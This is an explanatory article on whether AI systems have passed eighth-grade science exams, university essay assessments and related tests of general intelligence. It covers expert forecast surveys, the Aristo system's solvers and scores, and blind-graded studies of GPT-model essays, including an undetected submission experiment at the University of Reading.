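# Essays, science exams and military plans as tests of general AI: what has been passed and what has not

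## Why were essays, school exams and war plans proposed as tests of general AI?

People have used essay writing, school science exams and military planning to argue about how close artificial intelligence (AI) has come to human general intelligence. Around 2016, people often said that no AI system could pass an eighth-grade science exam (for American pupils of about fourteen), write an essay good enough to pass at university, or plan a military campaign from what it had read. They usually concluded that AI was still far from general intelligence.

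The claim no longer describes AI accurately. The Aristo system passed the multiple-choice part of the science exam in 2019, and commercial systems passed the US Army War College's oral examination in early 2026. How strongly these results indicate general intelligence depends on what each test required, who marked it, and why people thought these tasks were signs of it.

### Benchmarks, answer keys and graders

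AI researchers use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems and track progress from year to year. A recent one, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, including one about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* describes the exam's purpose as probing the outer limits of AI systems. The title reflects scores from January 2026.

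The hummingbird question is a *closed-answer task*, because its answer is a number that a few lines of code can check against a key. An *open-ended task* has many acceptable answers, so somebody has to judge how good each one is. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example from a history class: how did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution? Two pupils could reach opposite conclusions and both deserve top marks. To keep their judgments consistent, graders often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria and levels. A rubric might set how many marks are available for a clear thesis and how many for the use of evidence, but the grader still has some discretion in awarding them.

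Most of the systems that now attempt such tasks are *language models*, which are systems trained to predict text. In training, as the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, the model receives a passage with its last word missing and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should give "grapes" a very low probability and a word like "expected" a much higher one. Repeating this exercise over a vast amount of text produces a program that can write and answer questions. It can also act when engineers connect it to tools such as a web browser.

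*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Writers define it differently, and the definition greatly affects whether AGI can be said to exist. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they said is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a looser definition, requiring AI to do every or almost every task that people can do. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers using a still looser one, under which AI must do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists by that definition.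 The sample is small, but hardly anyone could have said the same of a machine that beats human workers at every task.

### The case for these tasks

By 2016, neural networks, programs that learn from examples, performed well on narrow tasks. They were nearly as good as people at identifying images and about as good as most typists at turning speech into text. But according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, each network needed extensive training for its own task, and little of that training carried over to others. The article adds that none of them was fit to write a magazine column. Sustained writing therefore seemed a sensible way to distinguish narrow skill from something more general.

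Chess had already shown that a program could beat the best human players at a game without having general intelligence. The rules of chess fix the legal moves, and the final position shows who won, so a program can look ahead through millions of continuations and choose the most promising. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely in this way in 1997, but it could do nothing else. Essays and campaign plans are harder to search in this way because it is hard to score the options. An essay has no list of legal moves and no final position that shows whether it succeeded, and a campaign plan has to deal with an enemy who follows no fixed rules and whose forces are partly hidden. Science exams are easier to pass without general intelligence, at least when they are multiple-choice, because a system may be able to look up the answers, and a blind guess among four options is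 right a quarter of the time.

Ordinary people also do much of this work, using knowledge that nobody taught them for the purpose. The survey by Grace and colleagues includes a sample question about what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave. A good answer needs a little physics, some idea of how houses are wired, and the common sense to tell a nuisance from a danger. A school exam tests a broad sample of this kind of knowledge. The argument applies least to war plans, because hardly anyone plans campaigns and those who do have trained for years. War planning was proposed for its breadth, since a planner has to combine geography, supply and politics with a guess about what the other side will do.

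Exams are also practical tests because people have already sat them, so there is a pass mark and there are human scores to compare with the machine's. GAIA, a benchmark published in 2023 by a team that included Meta's Yann LeCun, relies on that comparison. Gizmodo reported that people averaged 92% on its questions, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got no more than 30% of the easiest ones right even with tools, and none of the hardest. Those GPT-4 scores are no guide to present systems. The GAIA paper argued that AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on such questions. This argument has a weakness. A teacher can infer a good deal else about a pupil from a good essay because these abilities tend to occur together in people, but there is no guarantee that they do in a machine.

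Essays, exams and war plans differ from the Turing test, the best-known proposal for testing machine intelligence, because examiners judge the work itself rather than its resemblance to a person's. In the test Alan Turing suggested in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. A machine could therefore pass an exam with answers that no pupil would ever write. It could also give itself away in Turing's test by instantly multiplying two ten-digit numbers, though an examiner would not mark it down for that. Some definitions of general AI require both kinds of success. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes two popular questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that require a machine to pass a Turing test among other tasks. One question adds the SAT, an American college-entrance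 exam, and the other adds expert-level questions on any subject.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The best record of expert opinion from the period is a survey by Grace and colleagues. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, in May and June 2016. The questionnaire listed 32 milestones, and each went to a random subset of the respondents. One milestone was writing an essay for a high-school history class that would "receive high grades and pass ...". Another, much harder, was writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The list did not include a school science exam or a war plan.

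The 42 researchers who considered the essay estimated that it was 9.6 years away, in 2026. The 27 who considered the bestseller estimated 33 years, in 2049.

These are median years, and the term needs some care. Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. Half the time the questionnaire fixed the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years; otherwise it fixed the years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, so that Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone arriving within t years. Then they averaged the curves of all N respondents:

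F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The median year is the one in which F(t) reaches one half, so the group's pooled opinion is that the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it. A respondent could therefore accept a median of 2026 while thinking 2035 quite possible. The median also may not match any respondent's view. If half a panel were certain of success within five years and the other half were certain it would take at least fifty, the curve would stay at 50% for the 45 years between. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging both involve judgment calls.

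The same survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, around 2061. Taken together, the researchers expected machines to write good history essays some 35 years before machines could do everything, and to write a bestseller much closer to 2061. This makes essays an awkward test of general AI, because the researchers saw a good school essay as a fairly early step towards it.

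### How the forecasts aged

In 2023 Alexander marked each milestone on the list as reached or not, a job he calls hard and subjective. He dated the history essay to 2023 and gave the experts' forecast as 2023 too, which would make it exactly right. The published paper gives the forecast as 2026. Alexander used the median of the respondents' own predictions, whereas the paper pooled the two versions of the question, and the version with fixed years tends to draw later dates. This probably explains the difference. (His figure for the bestseller, 2046, is also three years earlier than the paper's.) By the paper's figure, the experts' forecast for the essay was about three years too late, which is still a good forecast. Over the whole list, Alexander counted six predictions that were too early and six that were too late. Only one missed the experts' 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI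 would by then beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

Alexander changed his verdict after looking at the second survey, from the summer of 2022, which asked a mostly new group the same questions. The median date for the essay had moved slightly, to 2025, while the date for the bestseller had moved much earlier, to 2032. By Alexander's count, nine milestones were reached earlier than this panel expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% range. Some had been reached before the survey went out. For example, a program beat leading poker players in 2019, but the panel predicted 2027 for that milestone. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, met five more that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

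Alexander suspects that the first panel was partly lucky. He argues that respondents in both years gave about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for middling ones and around fifty for hard ones, regardless of when they were asked. Such forecasts look prescient if the breakthrough happens to come on time, but foolish if the same interval is repeated six years later. The figures partly support him. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if respondents had simply repeated their earlier intervals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues similarly found that 15 of the 18 milestones they compared with the 2016 results had moved later.

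Alexander also found, more damagingly for the idea of a test, that the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to achieve the tasks had almost no correlation with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). In 2016 the researchers had placed Angry Birds three years away and the history essay nearly ten. By 2023, on his scoring, AI had achieved the essay but not Angry Birds. People chose essays and exams as tests because these seemed to demand general intelligence, but if specialists could not tell which tasks were hard for machines, that impression was a poor guide.

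*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, describes the questions asked in 2016, 2022 and 2023 as nearly identical, so the answers can be compared. In 2023 the panel gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do all but six of 39 tasks within ten years, and writing a bestseller was no longer one of the six exceptions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the median years for the two broadest questions.

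| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns lie more than fifty years apart in every round, though they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists. The answers also depended on the form of the question. In 2023, respondents who named a year put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The direction of change in the forecasts since 2022 is fairly clear, but the dates themselves are unreliable.

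### Three senses of "unsolved"

Such lists are hard to score partly because "unsolved" can mean that no system does the task, that no system does it reliably, or that there is no accepted test of whether one does. All three meanings appear in the surveys.

For the history essay in 2016, the word meant that no system did the task at all. One clear success is enough to disprove such a claim.

Some of the milestones also require reliability. The milestone for the strategy game StarCraft requires beating the best players at least half the time, and the one for mathematics requires producing publishable theorems "routinely". The essay milestone doesn't specify a success rate. If a system writes one excellent essay and nine poor ones, a pupil who can recognise the excellent one can still use it. But a military headquarters that receives ten campaign plans, nine of them bad, may be worse off than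 if it had received none. To show that a system is reliable, someone has to run many trials and report how often it succeeds.

There is no accepted test of whether an AI can write a bestseller. A place on the list depends on publicity and the name on the cover as well as the writing, and a machine's novel might sell out of curiosity. The survey question was only whether the book would be "good enough", and later rounds defined a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Sales figures can't settle whether either standard has been met. The problem is more serious for war plans, because the real test of a campaign plan is a campaign, and nobody can fight the same one twice to compare two plans.

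People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings. Suppose a critic said in 2016 that no machine could write a passing essay, and now that one has, says the essay isn't really good writing. Evidence could disprove the first claim, but it can't disprove the second until the critic says what good writing is and who will judge it. Enthusiasts also switch meanings when they treat one good example as proof that a system can do the job.

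## Has AI passed an eighth-grade science exam?

AI has passed part of an eighth-grade science exam. In September 2019 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, reported that its Aristo system had correctly answered more than 90% of a set of questions from New York's eighth-grade science exam. The set excluded all questions that had a diagram or needed a written answer, which left about a quarter of the exam. Newer language models have done well on diagrams and written answers, but on other tests. The New York exam also had a laboratory part that a program can't take.

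### The Allen AI Science Challenge

AI2 had first opened the problem to outside teams through the Allen AI Science Challenge, a competition it ran on the data-science site Kaggle from October 2015 to February 2016. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules and the result. Entrants received 2,500 eighth-grade questions to train their programs. A week before the end they received 21,298 more, of which only 2,583 were real. The rest were computer-generated decoys, included to stop anyone from answering the questions by hand. Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final entry, and the top three won $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000.

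Every question had four options. Some needed only a fact, such as the number of chromosomes in a human body cell. Others also needed reasoning, such as one about how city administrators can encourage energy conservation. The right answer was to lower bus and subway fares. To choose it, a pupil has to see that "energy" here means fuel for transport, and that people drive less when the bus is cheap.

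Random guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The best entry scored 59.31%, and second and third place were each about a point behind.

All three winners relied mainly on text retrieval, searching a large body of text for passages that match the question and an option. Chaim Linhart, who came first, had collected study guides, quiz sites, open textbooks and Wikipedia, and he credited much of his success to choosing these sources carefully. He fed the search results into 15 gradient-boosting models (each a series of small decision trees in which every new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) and averaged their output. By his estimate, search alone could reach 55%. The last few points came from exam technique rather than knowledge of science, because the models used the form of the question, such as its length or whether one of the options was "none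 of the above".

The runners-up, from the Luxembourg company Talkwalker, searched a much larger collection and also trained a program on flashcards to tell a term's real definition from a random one. Alejandro Mosquera, in third place, had his program compare the options two at a time, because it is easier to judge which of two answers is better than whether one answer is right. Neural networks did far worse than the retrieval systems, according to *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017).

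All three winners got a question wrong that asked what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The correct answer was that the continents are continually moving. Another option, that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, is true and any search will find plenty of text to support it, but it has nothing to do with earthquakes. The winners thought that scoring 80% or more would require deeper reasoning about meaning. Schoenick and colleagues agreed and concluded that retrieval, however sophisticated, would not be enough.

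### How Aristo answered a question

AI2 had been building Aristo since 2014, when the system scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade questions. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, describe the version that reached 90%. It contained eight programs, called solvers, that each attempted the question independently.

Three of the solvers used statistics about text. The simplest joined the question to each option in turn, sent the result to a search engine, and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. Another measured how strongly the words of the question and the option go together, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

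PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of finding the phrase x in a piece of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y together. If the two phrases are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm rises as they appear together more often. The solver averaged the logarithm over all pairs of phrases and chose the option with the highest average. The third solver, ACME, linked the question to each option through a list of 5,000 scientific terms.

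Another three solvers came closer to reasoning. TupleInference broke text into short facts (the Moon orbits planets, the Moon reflects light) and searched for the set of facts that best connected the question to an answer option. Multee used existing software for testing whether one text implies another, and combined its results for several retrieved sentences. The qualitative-reasoning solver dealt only with questions about how more or less of one thing affects another. It used 50,000 statements of that kind, for instance that sunscreen with a higher SPF protects the skin for longer.

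The last two, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, used pretrained language models, which means that the models had learned from a great deal of ordinary text before they met any exam questions. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words that its developers had blanked out. RoBERTa is an improved version trained on much more text. AI2 trained both further, first on nearly 88,000 questions from English comprehension exams for Chinese schools and then on about 9,000 science questions. To answer a new question, the solver put up to ten retrieved sentences in front of the question and one of the options, and the model returned a number, z, for that option. Once all four options had a number, the solver turned the numbers into probabilities:

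pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

The solvers' scores still had to be combined, and they were not on a common scale. A search engine's score and a logarithm can't simply be added. Aristo therefore worked in two steps. First, for each solver, it used questions with known answers to learn how to convert the raw score into an estimate, between 0 and 1, that the option was right. Then it learned how much weight each solver deserved:

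confidenceᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ᵢ + … + w₈c₈ᵢ)))

In this formula, c₁ᵢ is the first solver's converted estimate for option i, w₁ is that solver's weight, and b is a constant. The two language-model solvers received the highest weights. Aristo then chose the option with the highest confidence.

### The melting iron question

One exam question was how melting a block of iron affects its particles. The correct answer was that they move more rapidly. The other options were that they gain mass, contain less energy, or increase in volume.

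The retrieval solver runs four searches, one for each option. If a sentence states that the particles of iron move more rapidly when it melts, the solver will probably find it and answer correctly. But textbooks usually make the more general point that particles speed up as the temperature rises, in a sentence that shares almost no words with the question. Iron also expands when it melts, so a sentence about molten iron taking up more volume could closely match the fourth option, although the particles themselves have not grown. The solver scores matching words, so it cannot distinguish the iron expanding from its particles growing.

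A language model can make more use of the same general sentence about temperature. It has learned in pretraining that "melted" goes with heat and that "more rapidly" means about the same as "faster", so it can give the third option a high number even though few of the words match. Suppose the four numbers were 0, 0, 3 and 1. The formula would then give the third option a probability of about 81% and the fourth about 11%.

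In the technology site GeekWire's retelling, Aristo answers this question by retrieving the fact that particles move faster as they get hotter, linking "melted" to heat and "faster" to "more rapidly", and selecting the third option. That chain illustrates the qualitative-reasoning solver, which AI2 had also trained using BERT. Clark and colleagues say it is harder to interpret how the two main language-model solvers use the retrieved sentences.

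### The scores

The table shows the percentage of questions each solver got right on its own, followed by the whole system's score. The last column comes from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a larger collection of American school-science questions for grades 3 to 9. Its harder part contains only questions that both the retrieval and the word-association solvers got wrong, so those two have no score there. The qualitative-reasoning solver has no row because it attempted only a small subset of the questions.

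| Solver | New York grade 8 | New York grade 12 | ARC, harder part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 66.6 | 41.2 | – |
| Word association (PMI) | 69.1 | 47.0 | – |
| ACME | 67.7 | 41.6 | 20.4 |
| TupleInference | 61.4 | 35.4 | 23.7 |
| Multee | 68.9 | 56.0 | 37.4 |
| AristoBERT | 86.6 | 75.5 | 57.6 |
| AristoRoBERTa | 88.2 | 82.3 | 64.6 |
| Aristo, all solvers combined | 91.6 | 83.5 | 64.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the language models. On the grade 8 questions, AristoRoBERTa alone beat the best of the older solvers by 19 points, and combining it with all the other solvers added only 3.4 more, or four of the 119 questions. On the harder ARC questions, the combination scored very slightly lower than AristoRoBERTa alone. Aristo's score on the New York grade 8 questions also rose once it included these models, from 73.1% in 2018 to 91.6% a year later.

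With only 119 questions, chance could move the score by several points (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 85% to 95%). Clark and colleagues therefore also ran Aristo on the New York exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in the project's data, and it averaged 93.3% on the grade 8 papers. This second result makes it unlikely that Aristo scored well because of a lucky selection of questions. It is weaker evidence against contamination (test questions or answers appearing in a system's training data), because New York publishes its old exams online.

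Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. If a system knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Corrected for guessing, the winning score of 59.3% in 2016 becomes about 46%, and a score of 90% becomes about 87%. The correction lowers low scores more than high ones, so progress between 2016 and 2019 looks even faster. But the two results come from different questions. The competition used questions that AI2 had licensed from private companies, and Aristo scored a little higher on the New York questions in 2016, at about 63%.

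The formula assumes that a system either knows the answer or has no idea, but real test-takers are often somewhere in between. To see how far a system could get on hints in the options alone, Clark and colleagues trained a version of AristoRoBERTa that saw the four options but never the question. It scored 37.8% on grade 8, well above the 25% expected from blind guessing. With 37.8% as the baseline instead, Aristo's 91.6% corresponds to about 86%, so these hints explain little of the result.

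Another check made the questions harder by adding four wrong options chosen to confuse the system. At first the score fell by more than 40 points across all the test sets. After further training on questions of this kind, the loss shrank to about ten points, and to less than three on the grade 8 questions. Some of the remaining errors are ones few pupils would make. Asked what we call the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the solver chose "weather" from the original four options but "gradient" from the eight.

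### Did it need to reason?

The winners of the 2016 competition had expected that scoring 80% would require deeper reasoning. Aristo scored over 90%, but it is hard to tell whether it did so by reasoning. Aristo's team examined 30 wrong answers. In 17 cases the search had found nothing to support the right option, and in only four had it found good support that the system failed to use. This suggests that Aristo still depended heavily on finding the right sentence. Another eight were questions where no stored sentence could help, such as identifying the independent variable in an experiment on garlic and fungus. In one case Aristo retrieved several sentences saying that the Moon takes about 27.3 days to go round the Earth, but chose 365 days instead of 30.

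Other tests suggest that Aristo was doing more than matching sentences. The team wrote simple puzzles of a kind it had not trained on. Given short descriptions of four people and asked which of them was not tall, it was right 94% of the time. It also scored 98% on questions that combined two properties, such as who was both big and blue. It did worse at reversing comparisons, answering both a question and its opposite correctly 67% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It scored only 6% on counting, though a six-year-old could work out, for example, how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets some milk.

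The competition's winners were probably right about the limits of retrieval, which alone scored only about 67% on the New York grade 8 questions. But they were probably wrong to expect that the next step would resemble human reasoning. Peter Clark, who led the Aristo project, told GeekWire that the system struggled with hypothetical situations, such as what would happen if you pulled the leaves off a plant.

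### What the exam contained

New York introduced the exam in spring 2001, according to NYSUT, the state's main teachers' union. The New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test Manual for Administrators and Teachers* (2022) describes two compulsory parts. Pupils had two hours for the written test, which had a multiple-choice section and an open-ended one. In the performance test, they spent 15 minutes at each of three stations with equipment on the table; one station had a sorting chart and another had a ramp. Teachers marked pupils' written answers by hand.

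Clark and colleagues give the approximate make-up of the written questions in grade 8:

| Type of question | Share of questions | Did Aristo attempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no diagram | 25% | Yes |
| Multiple choice, with diagram | 25% | No |
| Written answer, no diagram | 5% | No |
| Written answer, with diagram | 45% | No |

The researchers left out questions with diagrams because they were interested in language and reasoning. They left out written-answer questions partly because the answers are complex to produce and partly because few of these questions remain once those with diagrams are removed. Over 13 years, only 38 of 482 written-answer questions had no diagram. But written-answer questions are rare only if the diagram questions are removed first. They made up half of the questions on the full exam.

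The state's pass mark was 65%, and 85% earned a distinction. Clark and colleagues say that Aristo would have earned a distinction if the same standard applied to the questions it attempted, but they call this a loose comparison. Aristo would have failed the full exam. If all questions carried equal marks, and Aristo guessed on the multiple-choice questions with diagrams and left the written answers blank, it would have scored about 29% on the written test. Laboratory work made up roughly 40% of the final mark, so with no marks for it, Aristo's overall result would have been below 20%.

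AI2 (2019) called the result the conclusion of its work on school science exams and said the team would move on to other problems in machine reasoning. At that point Aristo could handle a few kinds of diagram, such as food chains, but Clark told GeekWire that it could not read a map or a bar chart.

New York has since changed the exam. In 2009 the final mark combined the written and performance tests, according to the New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test Rating Guide for Part II* (2009), but by the 2023 edition of the guide it came from the written test alone. The current exam follows newer teaching standards, and pupils take it on a computer. Schools must still give pupils practical tasks, called Investigations, but the marks don't count towards the final score, according to the department's *Educator Guide to the Elementary-level (Grade 5) and Intermediate-level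 (Grade 8) Science* (2025). About 15% of the written questions cover content related to the Investigations. Each level has four Investigations, and Buffalo Public Schools' *Assessment Information* lists one on air masses and one called "It's Alive?".

Slightly more than half of the exam's questions now need a written answer. The NY Science Standards Wiki's *Spring 2025 Grade 8 Science Test* lists 25 multiple-choice questions and 28 written-response questions, in ten groups. The New York State Education Department's *2026 Intermediate-level Science Test Map to the Standards* (2026) shows a similar mix among the questions released this year.

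Pupils find the exam hard. In 2025, 34% of them answered the first question correctly, and only 1% answered the eighth correctly. WAMC's *Statewide testing data shows students improved in some subjects* (2025) reports that 44% of New York's fifth- and eighth-graders reached the proficient level in science that year, up from about a third the year before. A machine that passed the whole exam would do better than most of the children who take it.

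### Later models on the missing parts

There is no longer any doubt that AI can pass the part of the exam that Aristo passed. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the harder ARC questions, compared with Aristo's 64.3%. GPT-4 was a general-purpose model without solvers built for science exams.

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, scored 94.2% on AI2D, a separate AI2 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about diagrams from school science. Aristo's developers had excluded questions with these kinds of diagrams five years earlier. Both figures come from the company that made the models, and neither benchmark is the New York exam, but the results strongly suggest that AI can now handle multiple-choice questions with diagrams.

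There is less evidence on written answers. The best comparison with pupils uses the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a set of tests that the US government gives to a sample of schoolchildren. In 2024 Xiaoming Zhai, Matthew Nyaaba and Wenchao Ma reported on the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to 54 science tasks from the 2019 NAEP, which they marked with the official scoring keys. Both systems did better than most of the pupils who answered the same questions. These models are old, so their results are better read as a minimum for current systems. A mark on the New York paper itself, including the written questions that depend on a diagram, would be more convincing, ideally if the teachers marking it did not know which answers came from a machine. Those diagram questions made up 45% of the old paper. AI systems have succeeded on diagrams and on written answers separately, which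 makes a pass on these questions likely but does not prove it.

None of these results covers the practical work, in which pupils had 15 minutes to take their own measurements with the equipment in front of them. A language model can explain how to run an experiment with a ramp, and it could probably write up the answers if somebody else took the measurements. A machine would need at least a camera and working hands to take them itself.

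## Can AI write essays that pass a university course?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. One sample of its writing was a homework essay on the reasons for the US Civil War, which Alexander reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*

GPT-2's text on the American Civil War sounds like an essay because it uses techniques that pupils learn. It opens with several rival explanations of the war, then politely corrects readers who think it was about states' rights: "You're not wrong about that, but it's kind of misleading". A quotation from a Founding Father follows. But the argument doesn't develop. The next paragraph presents the states' rights explanation as the essay's own. The text lists "Gettysburg and Antietam and Gettysberg" among the battlefields and attributes a remark by John Adams to Thomas Jefferson.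 It mentions slavery only in the second sentence. Near the end is a question about why people's view of the war has "everything to do with the South and nothing to do with the South".

GPT-2 generated each word to fit the text before it, and it was much better at maintaining a style than at sticking to a claim. Alexander compared its writing to a dream, in which the setting is right but people and subjects come and go for no reason. No teacher marked the essay, but one of his readers guessed that it would get a B in a high-school history class, while another thought that the average school essay was more coherent.

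Professors did mark the work of its successor, GPT-3. They gave its papers mostly Bs and Cs but failed its creative writing, according to EDsmart's *AI Earned Mostly B’s and C’s in a 2021 College Study* (2026), a company press release. This was *blind grading*, meaning the professors did not know whether a person or a machine had written each paper. A grader who knows a machine wrote a paper may mark it down on principle, or mark it up because they are impressed that a machine can write at all.

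### The University of Reading experiment

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a blind test in real exams at the University of Reading in England in the summer of 2023. The university set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students, and the researchers used them to submit answers by GPT-4. The markers, who were academic staff and trained PhD students, did not know about the test.

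Students sat these exams at home, with their books and the internet. In three of the five modules they wrote four answers of up to 200 words each. In the other two they had eight hours to write one essay of 1,500 words. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a word limit and a request to cite academic literature. Its essays kept coming out too short, so they asked for 2,000 words, told it to continue when necessary, and joined the pieces without adding transitions. They discarded no answers and submitted the text almost exactly as GPT-4 wrote it, but deleted any list of references because the exam didn't require one.

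Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The other 59 scored, on average, just over half a British degree class, or about five marks, above the real students. Only 16% of the students' scripts beat the typical AI mark on the same module.

Scarfe and colleagues also estimated how often a group of AI scripts would beat a group of student scripts. For a module with n AI scripts, they drew n student scripts at random, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100,000 times.

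| Module | Type of exam | AI scripts | Flagged | Chance that the AI median was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first module | Short answers | 16 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 1, second module | Short answers | 16 | 2 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 2, first module | Short answers | 14 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 2, second module | Essay | 14 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Year 3 | Essay | 3 | 0 | 19% |

The study's overall figure of 83.4% is close to the plain average of the last column, but it does not show that only 17 of the 63 scripts were essays. The 14 second-year essays did very well, and nobody flagged any of them. The three final-year essays scored towards the bottom of the class. Scarfe and colleagues say this would fit the idea that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but they are rightly wary of concluding much from three scripts.

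The comparison has another weakness. Nothing stopped the real students from using ChatGPT, and the researchers think many did. Some of the "human" marks may therefore have gone to AI work that a student had edited, with edits that could have improved or worsened it.

### Humanities essays and later models

Psychology exams reward accurate summaries of research, but literature teachers want something slightly different from an essay. In 2023 Maya Bodnick, a student at Harvard, tried GPT-4 on seven first-year essays in the humanities and social sciences, including one on a passage from Proust. The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes first Harvard semester in humanities and social sciences experiment* lists the marks as three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a Pass, which average 3.57 out of 4 without the Pass. The graders were more alert than the markers at Reading because Bodnick had told them that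 either she or GPT-4 had written each essay. However, she assembled the essays from several of GPT-4's answers, and seven essays from one student's courses are a small sample.

Later studies used newer models, though none of those described here tested an AI alone on humanities essays. In a randomised trial, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write about 500 words of analysis. One group could use AI and had GPT-4o open on the screen. Graders who didn't know which group an essay came from rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to lift an average essay above 63% of the others. Since only about 70% of the group used AI, the gain for those who did was probably larger. However, the trial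 measured students working with AI, and most of them used it mainly for explanations.

In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) compared two models on take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich. The exams asked for proofs, which, like essays, are arguments that a reader has to judge. GPT-4o failed, while the newer o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers, passed and beat the median student on some exercises. The teaching assistants who marked the exams still found unjustified claims and misleading arguments in both models' answers.

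Ordinary marking also provides indirect evidence. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) reports an analysis by Igor Chirikov of marks at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. In certain courses heavily exposed to AI, the number of A grades rose by nearly a third after ChatGPT appeared. The rise was most common where students did their written work at home. This fits with AI-assisted essays widely earning good marks, though grades can also rise for other reasons.

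One very high score should be set aside because it apparently came from an AI marker. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exams, reports that 19 of 20 essays by GPT-4.1 received all 27 marks. Among 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks seven times and the other twice. The apparent AI marker, another GPT model, was also generous to the students, giving them 18.2 on average where the human graders gave 13.95. AI marking can also err in other ways. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models overrated the weakest work and underrated the best.

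Every model in these essay studies is old by late-2026 standards, so the poor marks, such as those for the three final-year essays at Reading, are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Why markers rarely object

The markers at Reading knew about ChatGPT, and some had run exam questions through it to compare the answers. Yet they reported very few of the scripts, partly because people are not very good at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on the subject, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German academic writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, where guessing would give 50%.

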